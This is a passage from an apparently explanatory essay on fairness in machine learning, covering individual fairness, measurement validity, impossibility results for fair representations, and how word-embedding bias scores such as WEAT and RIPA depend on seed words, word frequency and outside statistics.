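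Correcting the scores also requires the college to use group membership, which many anti-bias rules forbid. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) makes a similar point using a simplified German credit dataset. It explains each decision with a minimal set of facts about the person that guarantees that decision. For Yahya, a man the model rates a good risk, the set includes being single and borrowing to buy a car. The data contain no single woman borrowing for a car, so the explanation fits only men, even though it doesn't mention sex. Sonna and Grastien classify this as proxy discrimination. But they also judge the decision fair, because a matching set of facts about women, with the same age, savings and loan length, leads to the same rating. They conclude that "bias may be a necessary condition for fairness". This conclusion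 depends on the matching being correct, which they assume at the start, just as the college has to assume the 50 points.

### Testing the link

Friedler and colleagues treat their two assumptions as beliefs or strategic choices. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that people who build such systems should state their assumptions and then test them, as social scientists do when they measure intelligence or social class. The social scientists' tool is a measurement model, a statistical account of how a construct produces the recorded data. The simplest such model, for a person's height, is

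recorded height = true height + error

When height is measured with a ruler, the errors are usually small and random, so the average of many measurements approaches the true height. On dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their heights, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging a thousand profiles doesn't remove this error, and comparing the sexes using those profiles will overstate the difference in height. If the college's test takes 50 points off every B applicant, it has the same kind of error.

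Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability, whether similar inputs give similar results, from validity, whether the results are right. For reliability, they focus on whether repeated measurements agree when the construct has not changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that inferred teachers' effectiveness from pupils' test results. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, which suggests the scores were unreliable. But a perfectly reliable measure can still be wrong, as a test would be if it took 50 points off group B at every sitting.

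*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies this framework to language models used as judges, associates validity with systematic errors and reliability with random ones. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains that the difference matters for bias scores because a score with poor validity may measure some other bias quite well, while one with poor reliability may rest on a sound idea that needs a better implementation.

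Validity, for Jacobs and Wallach, is a matter of degree and has seven aspects. Applied to the admissions test, they come down to these questions:

| Aspect | Question about the test |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the test cover everything that belongs to ability, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with other, established measures of ability? |
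| Discriminant validity | Do they also track something else, such as access to tutoring? |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict things related to ability that the test doesn't include, such as later grades? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do they support what researchers already believe about ability? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to applicants and schools when colleges use the scores? |

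Several of these checks could help interpret the 50-point gap. If B students who scored 550 go on to get the same grades as A students who scored 600, the test probably understates group B's ability. If they get the same grades as A students who scored 550, it probably doesn't. But grades are measurements too, and the college's teachers may mark one group more harshly. Jacobs and Wallach warn of a "false sense of security" when one unvalidated measure agrees with another. For example, a second test with the same slanted questions would show the same gap. Checks can make an assumption much more or less credible, but each relies on some other measurement that the college has to trust.

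It also has to decide which construct it cares about. Friedler and colleagues describe one admissions office that is interested in applicants' achievement and intelligence at the time of admission, and another that is interested in their innate potential. B2's score of 550 may accurately measure what B2 can do now but be a poor estimate of what B2 could have done with better schooling. They note that people can also adopt "we're all equal" as a principle, holding that colleges should disregard differences caused by circumstances outside an applicant's control. Evidence that the test is accurate does not refute this principle.

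Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes of this kind are about values, and that mathematical language hides them from the people affected. They consider similarity itself a contested construct, and object that the phrase "as agreed upon by society" makes a good distance measure sound easier to find than it is. They also regard fairness to individuals and fairness to groups as conflicting ideas. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) argues instead that in principle both reflect the same moral and political concerns. The example of the six applicants partly supports Binns. A college that is certain of the 50-point error can add the points and satisfy both ideas, so the conflict here comes from disagreement about the scores.

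### Objections to the similarity rule

If so much depends on d, the rule that similar people should be treated similarly may add little by itself. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, raises four objections to using this rule as the definition of fairness.

A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, and so does a court that adds the same arbitrary amount to every defendant's risk score. Fleisher thinks that the people affected can rightly complain of unfairness, which means that similar treatment is not sufficient for fairness. Someone who defines fairness as similar treatment could reply that these are wrongs other than unfairness. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, hold that notions of fairness should be based on comparisons, and in these cases no comparison shows one person doing worse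 than another. Fleisher answers that fairness is hard to separate from justice, and that a definition which permits such cases is less useful for making machine learning ethical. Friedler and colleagues require that every possible decision go to someone, which excludes the college's policy but not the court's.

The next objection concerns researchers who derive d from human judgments of who is similar. Consulting many judges averages out random errors but not a prejudice that most of them share, just as a large sample doesn't correct self-reported heights on dating websites. Fleisher recommends checking the results against group criteria such as equal error rates, which can reveal a bias that shows up only in the aggregate. This is sensible, but researchers still have to interpret a gap between groups, as in the example of the six scores.

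Fleisher's third objection is that the rule is circular, because choosing d requires prior judgments about what is fair. He compares two universities that use race in admissions. At the first university, a system learns to prefer white applicants by imitating the admissions committee's past decisions. The preference predicts success accurately, because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The second university adds points to Black applicants' scores, partly because the test may be biased, and so counts a Black applicant with 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each university can write a d that its system satisfies. Only a moral judgment about the use of race can distinguish the two cases, and the similarity rule doesn't supply that judgment.

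One reply is that d is still useful for collecting such judgments and applying them consistently. Fleisher finds this reply promising but points out that it gives up the claim to define fairness. Defenders of the measurement view can add that the universities face different questions. The second university relies partly on a factual claim about the test, which it can check. The first may be predicting success accurately, but it has chosen the wrong construct, since success in a racist environment is a poor reason to admit someone.

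Fleisher's last objection is that some values can't be placed on a common scale. Bridget and Claire have the same grades and test scores, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. An admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 20 points higher. The committee agrees that her application has improved but still can't decide. Fleisher measures each applicant's distance from an ideal student. If the committee's indecision means that the two applicants are equally far from the ideal, Bridget is as far from it as Claire was before the retake and as far as Claire is after it. But Claire has moved closer, so no set of distances can match all of the committee's judgments.

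The argument depends on treating indecision as equality. A defender could say that the committee can't detect small differences, and that Dwork and colleagues only need the three distances to be roughly similar. That blocks the contradiction, but the value of d would then be more precise than the committee's knowledge justifies. Fleisher considers replacing the numbers with a partial ranking, which would constrain treatment less. He also notes that group criteria avoid the problem because they don't require measuring how similar two people are. He would keep the similarity rule as one of several tests, alongside group criteria.

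### Can one description be fair for every task?

Many researchers have tried to construct "fair representations", versions of a dataset that guarantee that anything built from them will be fair. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee this for every task. So even if the college settles what its scores mean and corrects them, it cannot give other departments useful data with a guarantee that anything they build from it will be fair.

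They begin with demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. Any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer must accept at least one kind of person in one group and reject at least one kind in the other. In a population containing only these two kinds, it selects everyone from one group and no one from the other. With the adjusted scores, the college's cut-off admits two thirds of each group. If next year's applicants all resemble A2, A3 and B1, it will admit everyone in group A and no one in group B. The selection rates are no longer equal because the applicants have changed, even if the scores still measure ability equally well in both groups.

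In the main theorem, the population stays fixed while the task changes. The theorem uses equalized odds, which requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. For example, two groups might each contain ten people who differ in whether they would succeed in law or medicine.

| Would succeed in | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 2 |
| Law only | 2 | 2 |
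| Medicine only | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 2 | 4 |

A perfect classifier for law makes no errors, so it satisfies equalized odds for law. If the medical school uses the same classifier, it accepts four of the six people in group A who would succeed in medicine and two of the four in group B. It also accepts two of the four people in group A who would fail and two of the six in group B. Both error rates differ between the groups. Any representation detailed enough for a perfect law classifier can be misused this way.

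Lechner and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Take two different tasks on the same population, where the groups' success rates are unequal in at least one of them. No representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also ensure that every classifier built from it satisfies equalized odds on both. (Tasks with exactly opposite answers are an exception that the theorem should have excluded. A representation that records only the answer to the first task then meets all the requirements.)

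These conditions are demanding because the guarantee has to cover every classifier, including one built by someone who wants to discriminate. A medical school that wanted only accuracy would use the perfect classifier for medicine, which makes no errors in either group. The theorem also doesn't establish how much unfairness remains when some loss of accuracy is acceptable. It is consistent with the many papers that report success, because the designers in those papers usually had access to the same population, and where necessary the same outcomes, on which they then tested for fairness. Lechner and colleagues doubt that designers often have this access in practice, since the applicants for a loan or a degree differ from one branch or year to the next.

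A feature can't be certified as fair on its own, because it may reveal group membership when combined with another feature. Suppose a lender asks two yes/no questions, and in each group half the people answer yes to each, whether or not they would repay. Neither answer alone reveals anything about group membership. But if everyone in group A gives the same answer to both questions and everyone in group B gives different answers, the two answers together identify the group perfectly. The lender could then use them to accept all of group A and reject all of group B.

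An extra feature never reduces the opportunities of a user who wants to discriminate or the options of one who wants to be fair. But for a user who cares only about accuracy, Lechner and colleagues prove that, in some populations, adding the same ordinary feature reduces unfairness when combined with one set of other features and increases it when combined with another. "Ban the box" policies, for example, stop employers from using criminal history in hiring. Whether they narrow the gap between groups depends partly on what else the employer records.

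## The view that embedding associations record facts about language and society

The lender and the college choose what to record about people, but training sets the positions of words in a word embedding, so nobody decides that "nurse" should lie closer to "she" than to "he". On the third view, those positions record how people write and, through that, how society is arranged.

### Why an embedding carries its corpus

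The skip-gram formula shows how the text gets into the vectors. If a word w and a context c occur together n times in the text and m times among the random pairs, the model's estimate that the pair is real fits best when it equals n / (n + m), which requires

w · c = ln(n / m)

Suppose "nurse" occurs with the context "her" 300 times in the text and 100 times in the random pairs, and with "his" 100 times in the text and 200 times in the random pairs. The best dot products are then about 1.10 for "her" and −0.69 for "his". A model that made the two dot products equal would fit the text worse. Since "she" also often occurs with "her", training tends to give "nurse" and "she" similar vectors.

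With only a few hundred numbers per word, the model can't meet every such target, so it keeps the broad patterns and loses detail. This compression helps the measurement. Caliskan and colleagues report that pilot experiments with raw co-occurrence counts gave much weaker results than embeddings do (whether embeddings also exaggerate the stereotypes in a text is a separate question). *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) likewise treats the training text as the source of a bias score and develops a method for tracing the score back to it.

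None of this makes the text right about society. For that, researchers need data that don't come from word vectors.

### Agreement with psychological tests

In one round of the Implicit Association Test, flowers share a response key with pleasant words, and in another, insects share a key with pleasant words. Most people respond faster in the first round, which psychologists take as a sign that people associate flowers with pleasantness.

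For the 2017 journal version of their study, Caliskan and colleagues chose tests of general attitudes that had published word lists. They used the psychologists' lists but left out some names that were too rare in the text. The vectors had been trained by other people. They then repeated the analysis with word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Effect sizes for the eight tests with a human counterpart were as follows.

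| Association tested | People | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers rather than insects with pleasant words | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments rather than weapons with pleasant words | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American rather than African American names with pleasant words | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male rather than female names with career words | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics rather than arts with male words | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
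| Science rather than arts with male words | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental rather than physical illness with temporary things | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young rather than old people's names with pleasant words | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

All eight GloVe results have the same direction as the human ones. If each direction were a coin toss, that would happen once in 256 attempts. But ranking the tests by effect size gives almost unrelated orders for people and GloVe (a rank correlation of −0.02), and the career test has the weakest effect in people but the strongest in GloVe. Because the human and embedding figures are on different scales, the match is in direction rather than size.

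With word2vec, the race effect falls by more than half and the age effect disappears. Caliskan and colleagues attribute this to the smaller corpus, about 100 billion tokens against 840 billion, in which the rarer names seldom occur. That is plausible, because the effect persists in the career test, which uses common names such as John and Amy.

Agreement between embeddings and tests on people is more convincing when the word lists were not chosen to produce it. One theory of stereotypes predicted that groups seen as warm would not also be seen as competent. The review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* reports that Kurdi and colleagues scored 20 social groups on warmth and competence and found that the two were positively correlated, both in embeddings and in implicit tests on people.

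It is less clear which human attitude an embedding matches. In *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*, Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019) distinguished sentences that name a group from sentences that mention typical members, such as people with typical first names. In English Wikipedia, the sentiment of sentences naming a group favoured African Americans, while the sentiment of sentences mentioning typical members favoured European Americans. They take these as explicit and implicit bias, respectively, and argue that WEAT mixes the two. Their method depends on sentiment-classification software, but the reversal suggests that a list of names and a list of group labels may not measure the same attitude.

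### Agreement with employment and census figures

Official statistics give a firmer comparison because they don't depend on reaction times. Caliskan and colleagues measured how strongly 50 occupation words were associated with female rather than male words in GloVe, and compared the results with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The correlation was 0.90, out of a maximum of 1. For 50 first names used by both sexes, the correlation with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 census was 0.84. The researchers called such associations "simply veridical", meaning that they reflect the actual distribution of women and men.

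Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, extended the comparison back to 1910. They averaged the vectors for male words into one vector and those for female words into another, and scored each occupation w by straight-line distance:

bias(w) = ‖w − v_men‖ − ‖w − v_women‖

A positive score means the occupation is closer to the female words. In the Google News vectors, a straight line relating these scores to women's share of each occupation in 2015 accounted for about half of the variation (r² = 0.499). The correlation is therefore about 0.71, although the review that describes Kurdi's work gives it as 0.50.

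For their historical analysis, Garg and colleagues used nine embeddings, each trained on one decade of books and other texts. The relationship held in every decade but was weaker, with r² as low as 0.123. A single line fitted to all the decades accounted for 24 per cent of the variation, and allowing each decade its own adjustment raised this only to 30 per cent. A given score therefore corresponded to roughly the same share of women whichever decade the text came from. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score moved towards the female side as women entered these occupations.

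The same method worked less well for ethnicity, which the team represented by lists of 20 surnames. It accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in Hispanic workers' share of occupations and 6.5 per cent of the variation in Asian workers' share. The team could not use it for Black Americans, because their surnames overlap too much with those of white Americans.

The embeddings also reflected attitudes. Surveys in 1933 and 1969 recorded which traits Princeton students attributed to Chinese people. Changes in the students' answers accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in how the embeddings' associations with Chinese surnames changed over the same period, though only a few traits appeared in both surveys.

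### Newer models

These results come from static vectors, whereas a language model calculates a new vector, called a hidden state, for each word in each sentence. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, used nine pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", to look for a gender direction in the hidden states of four small open models, and then placed 470 first names on it. In 65 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the classifier, a name's position correctly predicted whether most people with that name are women, compared with 47 to 59 per cent for a random direction. The positions also correlated strongly with the share of women among people with each name.

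Pleasantness can be recovered in a similar way. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the 50 pleasant and unpleasant words from the flower test to find a pleasantness direction in four models. The positions of other words along this direction correlated with human ratings at 0.75 to 0.87. Language models split many words into pieces, and these correlations use the vector of the last piece. With the first piece, they were between 0.37 and 0.71. The team chose the last piece because it agreed best with the ratings, which is sensible but makes the higher correlations a less independent test.

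Results for embeddings of whole sentences are more mixed. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied WEAT to synthetic job postings in two current embedding models. Postings in "agentic" language, which stresses traits such as ambition, were closer to male words than postings in "communal" language, which stresses cooperation, were. Effect sizes ranged from 1.01 to 1.45. But *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025), on a system for job-related text, found no significant effect in one of its tests on sentence embeddings.

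Models can portray workers as female more or less often than labour statistics would suggest. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked versions of the open model OLMo 3 for stories about workers without stating their sex. As in reality, few of the carpenters and most of the secretaries were women. But even before fine-tuning, the model made workers female more often than the statistics would suggest in nearly all of 84 occupations. In the 15 occupations that the team studied closely, each later stage of training raised the odds further. By contrast, *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that models describing pictures of faceless or obscured workers tended to default to men. Agreement with employment figures therefore needs to be checked for each model and each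 use.

### What the agreement justifies

Across 50 occupations, the embedding scores have a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in Bureau of Labor Statistics data, which are collected independently of any word vectors. That correlation is far too high to be chance, and there would be no reason for it if the seed words and distance measure captured only an analyst's preferences. It is good evidence that those words and that distance are adequate for ranking occupations by their share of women. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, it supports the convergent validity of the score.

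The evidence doesn't automatically apply to other purposes. Garg and colleagues' results for Asian workers show how much weaker the agreement can be with the same vectors and distance measure. The evidence also doesn't single out one correct choice of words, since other words might agree with the statistics just as well, so the view that no description is neutral could still be right. Watanabe's theorem leaves out purpose. Here the purpose is to match employment figures, and a different purpose could favour different words.

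A score that matches the data well on average can also be far off for a single word. Suppose women's share of the workforce has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across occupations. Estimates based on a correlation of 0.90 would typically be off by about 13 points, and those based on an r² of 0.499 by about 21. In the second case, if the score puts an occupation at 50 per cent women, the true share could easily be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. Garg and colleagues caution against dwelling on individual words for this reason. In their historical vectors, "hysterical" lost its strong association with women over the century while "emotional" gained one, but in the Google News vectors "hysterical" is still more strongly associated with women than "emotional" is.

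Correlation also does not detect a constant shift in the scores. In each of the historical embeddings, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to male words. The scores can rank occupations correctly and still place all of them too far towards men.

### Description or prejudice?

If the embedding of "nurse" is closer to female words because most nurses are women, its bias score may be an accurate description. This defence applies to occupations and first names, but not to the finding that European American names are closer to pleasant words, because there is no statistic for that association to match.

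Even for occupations, this view is incomplete. Garg and colleagues compared the Google News scores with people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. The ratings accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in the scores, and women's actual share of each occupation accounted for 45 per cent. The team then removed from both the scores and the ratings whatever the employment figures could predict. The remainders still had a correlation of 0.81, so where the embedding departed from the workforce, it tended to depart in the same direction as popular opinion. Some of this correlation may be an artefact, because a census category that fits the everyday meaning of a word badly introduces the same error into both sets of remainders. But the result is still evidence against the idea that the scores contain only employment facts.

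An accurate generalisation can also be wrong about an individual. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch language model from scratch and gave it sentences such as "She is a plumber". The vector for "plumber" often stayed on the male side despite the pronoun. Most plumbers are men, but the plumber in this sentence is a woman, and a system that relies on the vector could treat her as a man.

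Whether a score counts as bias depends on what the analyst compares it with. Suppose women hold 20 per cent of the jobs in an occupation but make up 30 per cent of its workers mentioned in the training text. An analyst converts the embedding's score to the same scale and gets 30 per cent, which matches the text but exceeds women's share of the jobs.

| Meaning of zero bias | Expected figure | Bias found |
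|---|---|---|
| Equal association with women and men | 50% | 20 points towards men |
| Agreement with employment statistics | 20% | 10 points towards women |
| Agreement with the training text | 30% | none |

Which benchmark to use depends on what the score is for, so no correlation can settle the choice. A historian of newspapers wants to know what the text contains, and an economist estimating employment from text wants the workforce figures. An employer using the vectors to screen applicants has good reason to want equal association, since a woman who applies to be a carpenter shouldn't lose points because few carpenters are women. Gadhia and colleagues use the labour statistics only as a reference point and say that models need not match them. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) compares the labour statistics with people's ratings of how male or female 106 occupations seem, which provide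 a further benchmark.

### Predictions for a change of words or distance

If bias scores record facts, replacing one reasonable list of words for women and men with another should leave most occupations associated with the same gender and ranked in much the same order. The sizes of the scores may change, as they do between GloVe and word2vec. Results should be most stable for common words and for associations that outside data confirm, and least stable for rare names. These predictions apply only if both lists represent the same thing. Swapping first names for group labels may change what is being measured, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison, so a different result wouldn't be evidence against the view.

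Changing the distance measure should also matter little. Garg and colleagues found that scores based on straight-line distance and scores based on cosine similarity had correlations above 0.95 in most cases. This is a weak test, because they had first scaled every word vector to length 1, which removes the main difference between the two measures.

The view would be harder to defend if two sensible lists of common words gave the same occupations opposite associations. A defender could then keep whichever list agreed better with the employment figures. No such figures exist for the pleasantness of names, so the analyst would have no comparable way to choose between lists.

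## Does a bias score survive a change in the words that define a group?

When a single word represents each group, a bias score often does not survive a change in those words. In word2vec vectors trained on Google News, one measure scores "surgeon" as male-leaning if the seed words are "she" and "he", but as female-leaning if they are "woman" and "man". Both pairs are common words for the same two groups. If bias scores simply recorded facts about language, such reversals should be rare and limited to words with hardly any leaning.

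### Ten pairs for the same two groups

Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions in those vectors, using one at a time the ten word pairs that define Bolukbasi and colleagues' gender axis. The pairs include pronouns (she–he), family words (mother–father), first names (Mary–John) and informal words (gal–guy). They compared four measures. Two, projection onto a gender axis and the association score inside WEAT, are identical when there is only one pair. The third, relational inner product association (RIPA), also projects a word onto an axis but keeps the word vector's original length. The fourth, the neighbourhood bias metric, takes a word's 100 nearest neighbours from a list of supposedly neutral words and subtracts the share that lean male from the share that lean female.

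| Measure | Agreement on direction (Fleiss' kappa) | Changes of pair that moved a score by more than one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Projection and WEAT association | 0.45 | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 66% |
| Neighbourhood bias metric | 0.29 | 71% |

Kappa is 1 when the pairs agree on every profession and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If female and male results are equally common, a kappa of 0.45 means that two pairs agree on about 72 per cent of professions, compared with 50 per cent by chance. All ten pairs gave the same direction for only about a quarter of professions under projection and RIPA, and for fewer than 15 per cent under the neighbourhood metric. The changes in size were also too large to dismiss as small fluctuations around zero. Two random draws from a normal distribution differ by more than one standard deviation about 48 per cent of the time, and these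 scores did so more often.

The difference vectors of the ten pairs, such as "she" minus "he", have an average cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, compared with zero for differences between random words. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, wide enough that two pairs can give the same word scores with opposite signs. Suppose, with invented figures in two dimensions, that the she–he axis is (1, 0) and the woman–man axis is (0.6, 0.8). A word at (0.4, −0.5) scores 0.40 on the first axis, on the female side, and 0.24 − 0.40 = −0.16 on the second, on the male side.

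Even capitalizing the words that define a group can change the measured bias. The bias directions under gal–guy and Gal–Guy agreed barely more than chance on the projection measure, with a kappa of 0.03. With she–he, the same measure put "surgeon" on the male side and "surgeons" on the female side. Zhang and colleagues also tested 26 animal words, such as "lioness" and "rooster", and the best average kappa with the animals' actual sex was 0.42. That test is rather harsh, because the list counts "dog" and "lion" as male and "duck" as female, although people mostly use these words for the whole species.

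Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the "bias" these measures find is an artefact of the measures. But some of the word pairs are weak. "Guy" is a casual word, "Mary" and "John" are individual names, and the researchers found that neutral opposites such as she–he were the most robust. Agreement on direction also depends on where zero lies. If one pair moves every profession the same distance towards "male", many directions change but the ranking doesn't. Zhang and colleagues did not compare rankings, so their results refute the prediction that professions keep the same gender when the analyst changes the seed words, but leave open whether professions keep roughly the same order.

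### Unbiased with respect to what?

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, make the choice of words part of the definition of bias. Skip-gram training pushes the dot product of a word and a context towards a target value that reflects how often they occur together. These targets form a table M, with a row for each word and a column for each context. Given a set S of word pairs, a word w is unbiased with respect to S if

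M(w, x) = M(w, y) for every pair (x, y) in S

By this definition, "door" is unbiased with respect to the pair male–female if it is as likely to appear near an occurrence of "male" as near an occurrence of "female". "Queen" and "nurse" are both biased if they are more likely to appear near an occurrence of "female", so the analyst has to decide which of the two associations is objectionable.

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed debiasing embeddings by subtracting from each word vector its projection onto the gender axis. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this gives the vectors that an unbiased text would have produced. If the embedding reproduces M exactly, w is unbiased when its dot products with the context vectors of x and y are equal. If every context vector is also the same multiple of its word vector, these dot products are equal when w · (x − y) = 0. Subtracting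 from w its projection onto the space spanned by all the differences x − y makes this product zero for every pair in S.

The conditions are strict. Real embeddings meet the first only approximately, because a few hundred numbers per word can't reproduce M exactly. The analyst must also leave the vectors at their original lengths, which Bolukbasi and colleagues did not recommend, and remove the whole space spanned by the differences, not just its main direction.

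The guarantee covers only the pairs in S. Removing the she–he part of the invented word at (0.4, −0.5) leaves (0, −0.5). This reduces its score on the she–he axis to zero but moves its score on the woman–man axis from −0.16 to −0.40, so the word is now more biased by that second pair. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that debiasing with man–woman likewise does not guarantee that words are unbiased with respect to policeman–policewoman, which may be why words still cluster by gender after debiasing.

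### How WEAT can create an association

By this definition, WEAT can find bias in an unbiased word. Suppose w has length 2 and its dot product with both x and y is 4, so that it is unbiased with respect to the pair. If x has length 4 and y has length 5, the cosine similarities are 4/(2 × 4) = 0.5 and 4/(2 × 5) = 0.4, and WEAT reports an association of 0.1 with x. Earlier work had found that the square of a vector's length grows roughly in line with the logarithm of the word's frequency. WEAT therefore needs x and y to be equally common in the text. (The exception is a word whose dot products with both are zero, since the lengths then make no difference.)

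The effect size has a separate problem when there is only one target word on each side. It is always at one of its limits, 2 or −2, however small the difference between the two words' association scores, s₁ and s₂. This is because the numerator is s₁ − s₂ and the denominator is the standard deviation of the two scores, which is half the distance between them.

Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to get opposite results for "door" and "curtain", two words that have nothing to do with gender.

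| Seed words | Difference in association | Effect size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| masculine / feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | "door" more male than "curtain" |
| girlish / boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | inconclusive |
| woman / man | 0.071 | 2.0 | "door" more female than "curtain" |

They describe the first and third results as highly statistically significant. But the test reassigns the target words, and two words can be assigned in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5 and is not reliable evidence. Caliskan and colleagues mostly used eight or more words on each side, which removes the guarantee of a maximal effect size. The reversal between the first and third rows is harder to dismiss, because it comes from the underlying associations rather than from how WEAT scales them.

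### Is RIPA more robust?

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose RIPA as a replacement for WEAT. For a single pair, it is

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

With several pairs, the analyst uses the main direction of their differences instead. For skip-gram vectors that meet the conditions of the debiasing theorem, this equals

k × ln [p(w | x) / p(w | y)]

where p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x, and k depends on how closely x and y are related. The score therefore has a plain meaning: it shows how much more often w keeps company with x than with y. It doesn't matter that one seed word is more common than the other, because each probability is relative to that word's own occurrences.

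They also claim that RIPA is robust to the choice of pair. If two pairs have roughly the same difference vector, they give roughly the same score, so replacing man–woman with king–queen "would have a negligible impact". Zhang and colleagues made this replacement, and 91 of the 320 professions, or 28 per cent, changed direction. The mathematical claim still holds, because it applies only to pairs with similar difference vectors, and in the Google News vectors these two pairs' difference vectors are evidently not similar enough. Across all ten pairs, RIPA was no more stable than projection, with a kappa of 0.42 against 0.45. When the pair stayed the same, the two measures agreed with each other at 0.83, so the choice of words mattered more than the choice between the two measures.

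RIPA can also compare an embedding with its training text. Ethayarajh and colleagues calculated the gender association each word should have, given how often it occurred near the seed words in Wikipedia, and compared it with the word's actual association in skip-gram vectors. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength of the association hardly changed (0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the embedding). It rose from 0.253 to 0.450 for 68 stereotyped words, and from 0.231 to 0.522 for 164 words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen". The female association of "nurse" rose from 0.190 to 1.047, while "architect" moved from slightly female to slightly male.

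They explain this by indirect association. Two words can end up close together because they share many neighbours, even if they seldom occur together. "Nurse" moves closer to "she" if its neighbours also tend to be neighbours of "she". The size of the effect is uncertain because the calculation uses estimated constants and takes its stereotyped words from analogies produced by an earlier embedding. This selection favours words that embeddings treat as gendered. Still, the result is evidence against treating a bias score as a direct measure of the text.

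### Common words and rare words

WEAT needs seed words that are equally common, but paired gender words can differ widely in frequency. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) counted 11.8 million occurrences of "he" in the English Wikipedia and 3.5 million of "she". "Man" is nearly twice as common as "woman", while "female" and "girl" are more common than "male" and "boy". Ethayarajh and colleagues had thought that the requirement usually did little harm to gender tests, because they believed words like "man" and "woman" occur about equally often.

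To test how this affects scores, they shuffled all the words of Wikipedia into random order. Every word kept its frequency but lost its context, so no word should have leaned either way. They used eight female and eight male seed words and averaged the results over five shuffled copies. Words with more than about 10,000 occurrences still leaned strongly male in both skip-gram and GloVe vectors, while rare words leaned female in GloVe. The same pattern had appeared in the unshuffled text, where a reader might easily have mistaken it for a fact about society.

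They also tried a score that directly counts how much more often a word occurs near the female seeds than near the male ones, which is the ratio RIPA is meant to approximate. In the shuffled text, this score leaned slightly male, but by about the same amount for common and rare words. However, it misses indirect associations, so the analyst has to list every relevant synonym, and it is noisy for rare words.

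A second experiment in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word was much rarer, while "she" stayed almost as common as before. In GloVe, common words moved towards whichever seed word was more frequent. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" leaned male. Results for african–european and rich–poor followed the same pattern. The strongest version of the experiment cut "he" more than a thousandfold, far beyond any imbalance in an ordinary text, so it is better evidence of the mechanism than of the error's likely size. The shuffling experiment is more worrying because it used the real frequencies.

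Word frequency is unlikely to explain the 0.90 correlation between embedding scores and women's share of occupations, unless occupations with more women also have rarer names. But it may help explain why the names of even occupations with equal numbers of women and men tend to be too close to male words.

### Names as stand-ins for race

Word frequency distorts bias scores more when the seed words are names. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained a shared word2vec model, continued training it on half a million tweets from each area, and ran WEAT with the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from Caliskan and colleagues. They then compared each area's score with measures of racial animus, first without controls and then controlling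 for the share of name occurrences in the area's tweets that were distinctively Black names.

| Measure of animus | Association with WEAT score | After controlling for name frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 |

All five associations in the first column are statistically significant, but none in the second column are. Controlling for poverty, education, population and region had not removed the first-column associations. Van Loon and colleagues' explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. Where few Black people live, few tweets mention distinctively Black names, so the embeddings place those names closer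 to the unpleasant words, and the score largely measures how rare the names are.

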